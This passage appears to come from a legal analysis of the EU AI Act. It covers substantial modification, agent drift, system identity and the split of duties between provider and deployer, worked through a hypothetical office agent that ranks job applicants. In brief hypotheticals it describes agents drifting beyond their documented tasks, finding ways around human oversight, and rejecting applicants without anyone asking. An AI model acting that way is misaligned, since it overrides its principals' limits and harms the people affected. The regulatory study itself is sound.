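The Blue Guide has its own test for software updates, which Nannini and colleagues set out. An update makes a new product if three things are true:

- It changes the product's intended functions, type or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.
- It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

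The AI Act is stricter than the Blue Guide. An update can affect compliance without creating a new hazard, and Article 43(4) applies whether or not anyone supplies the product again. The Guide is not binding, so the Act prevails where they differ.

Nannini and colleagues argue that this test fits software patches but not agents that adapt continuously, because drift is a gradual process rather than a single event. The agent may have left the range of behaviour that the original risk assessment covered, but it is unclear whether anyone has made a product available again when the same copy starts behaving differently. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

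The AI Act doesn't require a second supply, so the objection about making the product available doesn't apply. There is hardly a mismatch over leaving the assessed range either, since a test for modifications is supposed to detect that. But the lack of an event is a real difficulty, because when an agent changes a little every day, there is no obvious date on which the vendor must act and no new version for an inspector to compare with the old one.

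The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the cybersecurity of connected products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act. The European Commission announced final guidance on that law in July 2026, in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding but includes 67 practical examples. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, a manufacturer should examine whether an update adds interfaces or external dependencies, makes new kinds of attack possible, or significantly changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. In one of the examples, a system at first only displays data from machines, and an update that lets it control them is a substantial modification.

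Similarly, the office agent can do a new kind of damage if the vendor lets it change personnel records that it could previously only read. The vendor must still consider whether this update makes a new product even if it ships the new permission with a security fix, because under a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act it makes no difference whether a feature arrives separately or with such a fix.

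Schnurr recommends using this guidance's method but not its thresholds, because the AI Act covers much more than cybersecurity. For example, replacing an agent's model may change which applicants the agent rejects without adding an interface or opening a new line of attack.

### Adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues sort the ways an agent's behaviour can change after sale by what causes the change and whether the provider expected it.

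*Anticipated adaptation* is normal operation, in which the agent chooses tools from a documented list, adapts to examples within a session, or looks up documents before it answers. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.

*Continued learning* changes the model itself, for instance when the provider keeps training it on customer data. This may be a substantial modification unless the conformity assessment covered the learning and its effects.

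*Emergent drift* is behaviour that the provider did not anticipate. The agent may combine its tools in new ways and move beyond its documented tasks, build up memory that gradually changes how it works, or find ways around human oversight.

Memory can fall into more than one of these categories. If the vendor designed the office agent's notes, tested their influence and set limits on it, using them is anticipated adaptation. If the notes lead the agent to prefer applicants from certain schools, and the vendor never considered this, it is drift, even though the software is the same. Stored notes may also count as learning in the legal sense without any change to the model, because Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The vendor could then use the exemption for planned changes, provided it had set the limits in advance.

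The law firm Bristows notes that adaptation, learning and drift may look identical from the outside; a rejected applicant, for example, sees only the rejection. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to keep versions of an agent's running state, as with its code, by regularly saving its list of tools, memory contents and permissions. The provider could then replay past decisions. Without such records, it cannot distinguish a real shift from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

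They conclude from this that a provider cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. They reason that such a provider cannot show that the agent is still within the range it assessed, and so cannot meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, or monitor the agent properly after sale.

This claim is premature as a description of the present, because the high-risk requirements did not apply in April 2026, when Nannini and colleagues published their paper, and they still don't. It is much stronger once the requirements apply, because Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events relevant to identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification. A high-risk agent whose logs can't reveal drift fails this requirement, whether or not it ever drifts.

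But the argument depends on what "untraceable" means. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the intended purpose, which is less than an explanation of every shift. The office agent stores its notes as text, and the vendor can keep dated copies. So the argument rules out only agents with poor records.

Replaying old decisions is harder for a vendor that rents its model. To rerun the spring's rankings, it needs both the old model and the old notes, and the supplier may have switched off the old model. The vendor can ask for a contract that keeps old versions available for a time. Otherwise, it has to rely on its logs.

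A stricter version of the argument, requiring providers to prove with established methods that their systems stay within their limits, would rule out many more products. Nannini and colleagues themselves report that researchers have not yet published adequate methods for demonstrating compliance where several agents work together and drift, so few such systems could go on sale. That would be hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of AI systems, which expressly allows for adaptation after deployment.

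### Routine updates and cumulative change

Schnurr worries instead that AI companies, which update their systems constantly, could decide to improve them less often if every update might require a new assessment. He therefore recommends that the rules for substantial modifications should generally not cover routine changes, especially since providers already have to monitor their systems after sale.

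He accepts that a long series of small updates could then undermine the rule. As a possible backstop, he suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, and weigh this against the extra work for companies. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to the series. It says they are not responsible for the content, though a narrow rule would clearly suit them.

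Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose the vendor treats an update as routine if it widens the gap in shortlisting rates between two groups of applicants by less than half a percentage point. Ten such updates could widen the gap by almost five points without any single update attracting attention.

The vendor can avoid this by comparing each version with the one it originally assessed, not just with the previous one. The definition supports this approach because it refers to the initial conformity assessment. If this reading is right, the law already covers cumulative change, and Schnurr's backstop would mainly add a timetable. A timetable would be particularly useful for memory, which accumulates without a new release to prompt the vendor to check.

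Schnurr agrees with Nannini and colleagues that changes outside the assessed limits matter. They differ more over what should happen when nobody knows whether the agent is still within those limits. Nannini and colleagues would keep it off the market, whereas Schnurr's approach would often let the provider carry on until the next review. Schnurr's approach is sensible for minor updates to software whose mistakes people can easily correct. It is less attractive for an agent that can reject hundreds of applicants in a morning, because even a yearly review could come too late for most of them.

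### When one system's update degrades another

Schnurr also describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. Each vendor has assessed its own system, and each works acceptably by itself.

Before surgery, System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, with more cautious doses for patients System A has rated high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients to limit false alarms. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

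The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But System C may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

In a hypothetical example, System A used to rate 200 of 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 150 that way. At least 50 patients have moved into the low-risk group, where System C applies looser thresholds. System C's vendor tested those thresholds on the old low-risk group. If these patients are sicker than the rest of the group, the alarm may miss some of them when they deteriorate, and System D may then suggest sending them home too early.

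The definition in Article 3(23) fits this case poorly because it applies to one system at a time. System A changed as planned, and Systems B, C and D did not change. The definition of intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use", may offer a remedy. The vendor of System C could specify the version of System A for which System C's thresholds are valid. The update would then take System C outside its conditions of use, and the hospital would have a reason to stop and check. This works only if the hospital tracks which versions it is running.

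The same thing could happen to the retailer. If the office agent reads scores from a separate skills test, and the test company changes its scoring, the agent's rankings may shift without any change to the agent. A new language model does change the agent, because the model is part of it.

### The problem of system identity

Philosophers have long argued about when a thing that has changed is still the same thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies this question to the AI Act. Regulators and providers have to decide when an updated system is still the one that passed the assessment, so the Act depends on judgements about identity even though it never uses the term.

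Ferrario argues that an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same. The first is its function, or what it is for. The second is its "trustworthiness profile", the set of commitments it must meet to work properly, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The third is its overall level of trustworthiness, which measures how well it meets those commitments. The initial assessment sets the baseline, monitoring compares the system with that baseline, and a substantial modification legally makes it a new system.

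He illustrates this with an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease strikes mainly older people. For about a month, the provider retrains the system overnight, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The system remains as accurate as before, so the provider insists it is still the same system. But its explanations have become useless to patients' families, and many clinicians want a full reassessment.

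Unless the provider had planned the changes, the clinicians have the better case on Ferrario's account, because the new constraints and explanations altered the commitments in the profile. This seems right, since a provider could otherwise defend almost any change by pointing to a stable accuracy score.

To keep small fluctuations from triggering a reassessment, Ferrario proposes combining the measurements into a composite score with a few broad levels, and reassessing the system when it drops to a lower level. But the Act's requirements apply separately, and if the office agent became more accurate and less fair, its overall level might not change. The provider would also choose how much weight each measurement gets, though Ferrario wants it to declare and justify the choice. A composite score could still serve as an early warning, as long as the provider also checks each requirement separately.

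Ferrario also considers whether two copies or variants count as the same system at a given moment. This matters because an inspector who finds a fault in one copy needs to know which others it affects. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for high-risk systems outside existing product laws. By Ferrario's own criteria, if stored notes have made one customer's office agent less fair than another's, the two are different systems, even though they have the same code, name and version number.

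This argument is conceptual, and Ferrario doesn't claim to have tested it in practice. Philosophy may not supply the threshold either. Pacchiardi and colleagues studied the related question of when an altered general-purpose model becomes a new one. They see no objective and meaningful point at which this happens, and regard the choice of threshold as a matter of law and policy.

### Why providers may describe the assessment broadly

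Since planned changes don't count as substantial modifications, a provider benefits from planning for as many as possible. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the burden of later reassessment. The vendor of the office agent might state that the agent works with "current and future models", learns from customer feedback and supports additional tools. Almost any later change would then appear to fall within the plan.

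Ferrario likewise expects companies to exploit vague rules to avoid reassessment. He also thinks it practically impossible to anticipate and assess every permissible change, particularly for generative AI. Providers that want to avoid reassessment therefore also have a good excuse for being vague.

A vendor that wants its assessment to cover five models should either test the agent with all five or commit to firm limits and tests for each new one. If authorities accept only changes that the vendor assessed in one of these ways, a broader plan takes more work, which largely removes the incentive to make it too broad. But the vendor assesses its own agent, so a plan with no real assessment behind it may go unnoticed until an inspector asks for the file.

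At the classification stage, by contrast, vendors have an incentive to describe an agent's purpose narrowly, because doing so can keep it outside the high-risk rules. The best file for a vendor would therefore combine a narrow purpose with a broad list of future changes.

### The office agent with an assessed baseline

Suppose the vendor accepts that its agent is high-risk and assesses it for ranking job applicants, but not for decisions about existing staff. The assessed version requires a manager to approve each rejection. The table shows how the definition applies to later changes under the wider reading of when a change affects compliance.

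| Source | Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's instructions | The manager tells the agent to clear the backlog of applications | No, this is the assessed use |
| Deployer's instructions | The retailer sets the agent up to rank staff for promotion | Yes, the purpose is new |
| Provider's update | The vendor fixes a fault in the calendar tool | No |
| Provider's update | The vendor removes the approval step for rejections | Yes, it affects human oversight |
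| Model replacement | The new model passes the tests in the vendor's plan | No |
| Model replacement | The agent switches to the new model automatically and without tests | Yes |
| Memory | The notes influence rankings within limits the vendor tested | No |
| Memory | The notes lead the agent to favour certain schools, which the vendor had not considered | Yes |

The promotion example resembles one of Schnurr's cases, in which a retailer's HR department uses an applicant-ranking system to judge its own employees. The department gives the system performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

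He leaves open what happens if the department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides. The best answer is probably that the vendor must assess the whole range of settings it offers, so that any change within that range is foreseen. If the vendor tested only the default settings, the retailer may go outside the assessed range without knowing it.

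The untested model replacement is more controversial, since the new model may be just as good. But the model produces every ranking, so it would be strange to treat it as less important than the operating system, which Recital 128 gives as an example. Without tests, the vendor has no basis for claiming that the agent still complies. Schnurr says the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update.

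Drift through memory should be easier to deal with than most other drift, because the vendor can return the agent to the state it assessed by deleting the notes or restoring an earlier copy. This will usually be quicker than a new assessment, and it affects only the customer whose agent has drifted. It doesn't help people the agent has already rejected, and it isn't possible if the provider has trained the customer data into the model and kept no earlier version.

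### The office agent without one

If the vendor consistently excludes recruitment and the other high-risk uses from its materials, it sells the agent without any conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that the framework for substantial modifications doesn't apply in the same way to such general-purpose systems, because it compares a system with an assessed baseline, which this agent doesn't have.

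High-risk agents covered by the grace period raise a similar problem. Recital 177 treats the significant design change that brings them under the Act as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the vendor of such an agent never did an initial conformity assessment in which it could have planned a change, so on a strict reading, the first model replacement after the cut-off could end the grace period. The vendor would no doubt reply that regular model updates were always part of the design.

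Most changes to the office agent sold under the narrow description do not affect its legal status. The vendor can replace the model, remove the approval step or add ten more tools without triggering Article 43(4), which applies only to high-risk systems that have already undergone an assessment. The agent's status depends on whether its intended purpose becomes a high-risk one, and new sales material could make it so without any change to the code.

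The manager's instruction to clear the backlog may also make the agent a new product. It puts the agent to a high-risk use that the vendor had excluded, and under Article 25(1)(c) this change of purpose makes the system high-risk. Whoever the Act now treats as the provider must then put the agent through its first conformity assessment. The result is less certain if the manager only asks for summaries of the CVs and then ranks the candidates personally. Schnurr warns that too low a threshold here would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems.

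Drift is the hardest case without a baseline. The retailer might use the agent only to schedule interviews, as the vendor intended, but the agent might start offering the first appointments to applicants who reply quickly, until slower applicants no longer get one. The agent would then in effect be selecting candidates, even though the vendor had not changed its materials and the retailer had not asked it to select anyone. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour, and asks for guidance on who is responsible. Under current law, the agent probably remains outside the high-risk rules until the retailer notices what it is doing and decides to let it continue.

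## Who is responsible when the deployer directs the agent

If the office agent rejects job applicants in a way nobody asked for, an inspector can turn to the vendor, which built the agent and chose its tools, or to the retailer, which gave it the task and let it send the emails. The AI Act gives each company its own duties, and Article 25 can move the provider's duties to a customer who changes what the system is for. Article 25 works when a customer deliberately puts an agent to a new use, but much less well when the agent takes on a new use without the customer's direction.

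Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed high-risk rules, so suppose again that the vendor first sells the agent in January 2028.

### Provider and deployer

Broadly, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for its design and the deployer for its use. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires the provider to ensure the system meets the essential requirements and to put the provider's name on the system, its packaging or its documents. The deployer doesn't have to assess the system, but must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how it performs.

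Digitalisierung & Recht applies the roles of provider and deployer to common ways of obtaining an agent. A company that buys a finished agent as a service is usually only a deployer. One that builds an agent on somebody else's model and offers it to customers under its own name is a provider. A company that builds an agent for internal use is both, because putting a system into service under its own name is enough to make it a provider. If the retailer's IT department had assembled the office agent, the retailer would have been the provider from the first day, even without a sale.

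Some businesses fit neither role neatly. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A consultant who connects the agent to the retailer's databases and writes its standing instructions is an integrator in the ordinary sense, but has no clear role under the Act unless the work changes the agent enough to make the consultant a provider.

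The Act assigns the parties their roles, so they can't simply choose them by contract. Since November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make telephone calls for its users in the United States, and according to Digitalisierung & Recht, the terms of use make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible. In the EU, a contract may determine which company pays for a mistake, but it generally can't relieve the vendor of its duties towards the authorities.

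### Three ways to become a provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* contains the current wording, including the amendments of July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
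- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that the system becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the easiest case to recognise. If the retailer renames the agent and supplies it to its franchisees, the franchisees will reasonably regard the retailer as responsible for it. Rebranding is also the only case in which Article 25(1) lets the companies allocate the obligations differently by contract.

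Whoever makes a substantial modification to the agent is its provider and has to reassess it. The vendor therefore remains the provider if it removes the approval step for rejections in an update, but the retailer becomes the provider if it removes the step itself.

A system's purpose can change without any technical change to the system. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool around it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the chat system works as before.

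A retailer that ranks applicants with an agent the vendor has assessed for that task has only a deployer's duties. If it uses an agent that was never meant for hiring, it must manage the risks, write the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment, register the system and monitor it. Hardly any retailer could do all this, so the rule mainly pushes companies to buy a tool that someone has already assessed. That is reasonable, but a manager can break the rule with a one-sentence instruction asking some other agent to rank applicants.

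The phrase "has not been classified as high-risk" also creates a problem if the vendor misclassifies the agent. Suppose the vendor's brochure promises help with any office task, but the vendor concludes that the agent is not high-risk. Read literally, Article 25(1)(c) might then make the retailer the provider. But under the European Commission's draft interpretation, the agent's intended purpose already included ranking applicants, so the retailer hasn't changed it. This interpretation is better, because otherwise a vendor could pass its duties to its customers by misclassifying its own product.

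### What the original provider still owes

When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". For the office agent, that system is presumably the copy the retailer uses for hiring. The vendor remains the provider of the agents its other customers use.

Under Article 25(2), the vendor must still cooperate closely with the retailer and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs, particularly for the conformity assessment. The amended text specifies that this includes, where relevant:

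- enough technical documentation to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This could help the retailer a great deal, because the vendor may know, for example, that the agent ranks applicants less reliably when their CVs are in different languages. The vendor may still protect its trade secrets.

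The vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not change the agent into a high-risk system. The same exclusion helps keep the agent out of the high-risk category. A vendor that has honestly ruled out a use shouldn't have to prepare a file for it. But the retailer will find it very hard to assess the agent without that file, so in practice it will have to stop using the agent for hiring.

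Schnurr asks where the vendor should put such an exclusion and whether it must back it up with technical safeguards. Article 25 does not specify either. But if the vendor's own examples promote using the agent for hiring, the exclusion fails under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, and it would be odd for a failed exclusion to still free the vendor from its duty to cooperate.

The exception is also badly drafted, because it sets aside all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. Read literally, a vendor that excludes high-risk use would remain a provider alongside the retailer. The legislators probably did not intend this, since the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation. The literal reading would also make little difference if the vendor remained the provider only of the non-high-risk agent it sold.

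### Suppliers of models and tools

Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process that a high-risk system uses. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

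Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. Schnurr pointed out in June 2026 that a vendor that rules out such use might escape the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) but still owe much the same help under Article 25(4), as the supplier of a system that a retailer now uses for hiring. The July amendments did not resolve this.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes applying Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. A clear exclusion would be evidence that no such contract exists. It would not protect a supplier that advertised its product for high-risk uses, or that knew about such a use and accepted it. This would be a fair result, but the text of Article 25(4) doesn't mention such a contract as a condition, so a court might not agree.

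Another question is who must conclude agreements with whom. Suppose ten of the office agent's 20 tools come from outside companies. If the retailer becomes the provider and needs an agreement with every supplier, it has to negotiate with the vendor, the model supplier and ten tool companies, some of which it has never heard of. Schnurr would prefer a chain, in which the retailer has an agreement only with the vendor, and the vendor obtains what it needs from its own suppliers. He finds some support for this in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", but concedes that Article 25(4) mentions only direct agreements.

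Neither arrangement works for services the agent finds by itself. The agent may open any website that seems useful, and the website's owner won't know that a recruitment system is reading the page. Such sites are often free to use but rarely have an open-source licence, so the exemption rarely applies. Under Schnurr's proposal, Article 25(4) wouldn't apply to them. That must be right, because otherwise every website an agent visits could become a supplier with duties under the AI Act.

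Schnurr also suggests that the more a component affects the system's risks, the more information the provider should be able to request about it. The model supplier should therefore expect detailed questions about bias, while the company behind the calendar tool should not.

### The deployer's own duties

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a company that remains a deployer. These duties apply only if the system is high-risk, so a retailer that uses the office agent to book meeting rooms has none of them. The lighter rules on transparency and AI literacy may still apply.

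The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions for use. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer therefore needs someone who understands recruitment, knows where the agent tends to fail and has the authority to overrule it. A junior employee who has to approve every rejection under time pressure would not meet this standard.

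Article 26 requires the retailer to ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It doesn't mention an agent's memory. But if the managers' past invitations go into the agent's notes and the agent uses those notes to rank new applicants, it is reasonable to regard them as input data, at least where the retailer can edit or delete them.

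The retailer must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the vendor. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Read literally, this duty to suspend does not cover dangers that arise because the retailer ignored the instructions. But a retailer that ignores them is already breaching its duty to follow them, and it would be strange if it could keep using the agent because the danger was its own fault.

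The retailer must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months, to the extent it controls them. With a hosted agent, the vendor may hold most of them. The retailer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Before using the agent on its own staff, it must inform them and their representatives.

These duties depend heavily on what the provider writes. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren argues that deployers have no standard way to specify before purchase, or check afterwards, how an agent should coordinate with their other automated systems, what it should log or where it must stop. Nugteren, a fellow at the Mila institute in Quebec who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, adds that deployers can't verify such behaviour if providers don't have to document it. A large retailer may be able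 to negotiate a detailed contract, but a shop with 12 employees will have to accept the vendor's terms.

### Private users

A person who uses an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Article 2(10) of the AI Act also exempts such people from deployers' obligations (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Digitalisierung & Recht notes that the exemption ends as soon as someone uses an agent for a club, so the volunteer secretary of a football club could be acting for a deployer.

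The exemption is sensible for most private uses, since there is little reason to make people keep logs of their holiday bookings. But private users can also use agents in ways that affect other people. Parents looking for a nanny might tell an agent to go through 60 applications and send rejections to the unsuitable applicants. If this counts as a purely personal activity, the parents don't have to follow the instructions for use, understand the agent's weaknesses, check the rejections or stop using the agent if something looks wrong. The applicants may be treated as unfairly as the retailer's applicants.

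The vendor still has its duties as provider. If the agent is high-risk, the vendor must have assessed it and must monitor it, though without any help from a deployer. If the vendor consistently excluded hiring as a use, the agent isn't high-risk when sold. In that case, Article 25(1)(c) could in theory make the parents the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it also applies to any "other third-party". But a court seems very unlikely to require a conformity assessment from a family, so probably no one has any duties under the high-risk rules.

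One family's unfair rejections may not matter much to a market surveillance authority, but such rejections might matter if a million families use the same agent. The provider is then the only party the authority can realistically approach.

### A purpose that nobody chose

If the vendor has assessed the agent for ranking applicants, responsibility is fairly clear even though the retailer's order is vague. The vendor is the provider, the retailer is the deployer, and both have duties however the manager words the task.

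The outcome is different if the vendor has excluded hiring in all its materials. The agent isn't high-risk when the retailer buys it, so the vendor has no duty under Article 9 to consider foreseeable misuse, and Article 26 doesn't apply to the retailer. The manager then asks the agent to clear the backlog, which is a lawful request, and the agent decides to rank the applicants. The high-risk rules now impose duties only if someone has modified the agent's intended purpose.

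Schnurr objects that Article 25(1)(c) assumes somebody deliberately decided to use the system for the new purpose. An agent connected to a company's information systems may contribute to a high-risk purpose as one step in a broader task, without anyone deciding that it should. The article's wording supports him because it refers to modifying a system's "intended purpose". An agent has no legal intentions of its own, so if neither company intended the ranking, it is difficult to identify an intended purpose that anyone modified.

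Schnurr describes a similar problem with human users. A company might license a general assistant for all its employees, and the HR staff might gradually start using it to compare candidates' skills and degrees while still ranking them by hand. At a university, teachers might use such an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions but grade the answers themselves. The assistant may influence the result in both cases, even though neither organisation decided to buy an AI system for selecting or grading people.

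The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it could have foreseen this use. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An office agent that reads email and personnel files will eventually come across job applications. Nannini and colleagues consider it a basic task of the provider to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider that did this properly would have included job applicants among the affected people.

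The vendor also controls the tools and default settings. It could leave the personnel database out of the agent's tools, require confirmation before the agent emails anyone outside the company, or make the agent ask before it chooses between people. One such default protects every customer's applicants. Without it, thousands of managers would each have to notice the problem.

The main difficulty is that the Act imposes the duty to deal with foreseeable misuse only on providers of high-risk systems. Extending it to every agent that could foreseeably rank job applicants would in effect classify agents by what they can do, which the Commission's draft guidelines reject. It might also make agents less useful, because a cautious vendor could block every task that involves a CV.

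There are two reasons to hold the retailer responsible as the deployer. First, it has authority over the task. A manager who tells a human assistant to clear the backlog is responsible for the outcome, even if the assistant chose the method. Second, the retailer knows that the files are applications for real jobs and how many people are waiting, and it can check the folder of sent emails. The vendor may know none of this.

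The comparison with a human assistant is imperfect because most assistants would realise they shouldn't reject 300 people without asking, and the manager could rely on that. An agent may reject them all in a few minutes, through steps that nobody sees. Schnurr's warning about turning ordinary users into providers also applies here.

### Ways to divide the responsibility

The EU divided responsibility differently in July 2026, when it banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, a provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for this purpose, or if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to generate such material deliberately, not if the system does so by accident.

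A similar rule for the office agent would hold the vendor responsible if ordinary office instructions regularly led the agent to rank job applicants and the vendor had taken no reasonable steps to prevent this. The retailer would be responsible only if it wanted a ranking. The rule is attractive because it would give the vendor a reason to fix its defaults and would keep an unsuspecting customer from becoming a provider. But the ban concerns material that is almost always unlawful, whereas ranking applicants is legal and often useful. A court could hardly read this division of responsibility into Article 25 as it stands.

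The most workable reading of the current text is probably to ask what a reasonable manager would expect the agent to do. Clearing a backlog of job applications requires deciding what to do with the applicants, so the manager who ordered it can't credibly claim that selection was no part of the purpose, even if the ranking came as a surprise. On this reading, the retailer becomes the provider.

If the manager had only told the agent to get the unread emails down to zero, and the agent had found the applications and rejected most of them, the retailer would not really have chosen to use the agent to select candidates. As with an agent that drifts into selecting candidates, the retailer would become the provider only once it noticed and let the agent continue. For the rejections sent before then, probably neither company would have had any duties under the high-risk rules, although EU data protection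 and product liability laws may still apply.

In December 2025 the European Commission announced that the AI Office would develop guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, as MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported. The guidelines do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Schnurr wants them to cover both emergent purposes and cases where staff's everyday use gradually moves a general system into high-risk work.

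### What a provider can see of its customers' use

Most arguments for holding the vendor responsible assume that it could find out what its customers are doing. How much it can see depends on where the agent runs.

If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, every instruction, document and tool call passes through them, so the vendor could detect that the agent is reading CVs and sending rejections. But its contracts may forbid it from reading customers' data, and with thousands of customers it would need software to search for signs that agents are being used for hiring.

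The model supplier usually sees less. It receives text through an interface and returns the next step, and it does the same for many other companies' products. It may see a CV without knowing which retailer is using it, whether the vacancy is real or whether a person will check the result. Schnurr thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for providers of general-purpose systems with many customers to monitor every downstream use. He adds that a provider with few customers may not see much either.

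If the agent runs on the retailer's own machines, the vendor may see nothing after delivery unless the software reports back and the retailer allows it to. The retailer could use the agent in hiring for years without the vendor knowing.

Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. If the modification makes the customer the new provider of a high-risk system, it must register the system in an EU database, where the original provider might find it. But a customer that doesn't realise it has become a provider won't register the system.

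Customers can also split a task between products. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two language models that were each safe on their own produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when used separately. The experiment was about deliberate misuse, but the retailer could do something similar by accident. It might use the office agent to summarise CVs and another company's agent to compare the summaries, so each provider would see only a harmless-looking part of the selection process.

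Nugteren proposes assigning responsibility according to what each party can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact with other systems, and state which interactions they haven't tested. System providers and deployers, who see the actual setting, would have the main responsibility for testing there. This is fairer than blaming a company for something it couldn't have known. However, it gives vendors a reason not to look, since seeing less would reduce their responsibility.

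A better test would be what the provider could reasonably see and control. The recitals on the ban on intimate images take this approach, suggesting that providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could have ways to track and report misuse, in line with privacy law. The vendor of a hosted office agent could similarly provide a warning that appears when the agent starts handling job applications. Nobody at the vendor would have to read the applications, and the manager would learn about the problem before any rejections went out.

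### The office agent under three instructions

The table applies these rules to the office agent. In the middle column, the vendor has assessed it for ranking applicants, and its instructions require a manager to approve every rejection. In the right-hand column, the vendor has consistently excluded hiring.

| Manager's order | Agent assessed for ranking | Agent with hiring excluded |
|---|---|---|
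| "Rank these applicants and reject the bottom half" | Vendor is the provider, retailer is the deployer | Retailer becomes the provider |
| "Clear the backlog of job applications" | Vendor is the provider, retailer is the deployer | Retailer probably becomes the provider |
| "Send the rejections without waiting for my approval" | Retailer breaks the instructions for use, and the vendor may share responsibility | Retailer becomes the provider, if it wasn't already |

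Responsibility is straightforward when the retailer gives an explicit order. With the assessed agent, the vendor is responsible if the rankings are biased because of how the agent works. The retailer is responsible if it gave the agent unsuitable data or assigned nobody competent to oversee it. With the other agent, the retailer has chosen a use that the vendor ruled out, so it can't demand the vendor's help under Article 25(2).

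The vague order should make no difference for the assessed agent. People often give agents short, imprecise instructions, so the vendor should have tested such orders and explained in the instructions for use how the agent handles them. With the other agent, the retailer could argue that it never asked for a ranking, but that argument would be more likely to succeed with the order about unread emails than with this one.

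If the manager tells the assessed agent to skip the approval step, the result depends on how the vendor built that step. If ordinary software holds each rejection until a manager approves it, the order has no effect. If the step is only a sentence in the agent's standing instructions, the model may obey the manager. The retailer then breaks Article 26 by ignoring the vendor's instructions for use. But the vendor has also failed to guard against an obvious misuse, since busy managers can be expected to try to skip approvals. An authority can take action against both.

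If the retailer saves the order as a standing instruction, this is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Under Article 25(2), the vendor would then no longer be the provider of the retailer's copy, even though the retailer could remove the safeguard only because the vendor had built it so weakly. The authority can still pursue the vendor over the version it sold, because every other customer's agent has the same weakness.

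## How authorities learn that an agent's behaviour has changed

An authority has to learn that something is wrong before it can act against the vendor or the retailer. It has no connection to the running agent, and the companies keep the agent's logs and the results of the vendor's monitoring. The authority therefore depends mostly on companies reporting their own problems and on complaints from the public.

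Suppose again that the vendor first sells the office agent in January 2028, and that it has assessed the agent for ranking job applicants.

### What the logs contain and who keeps them

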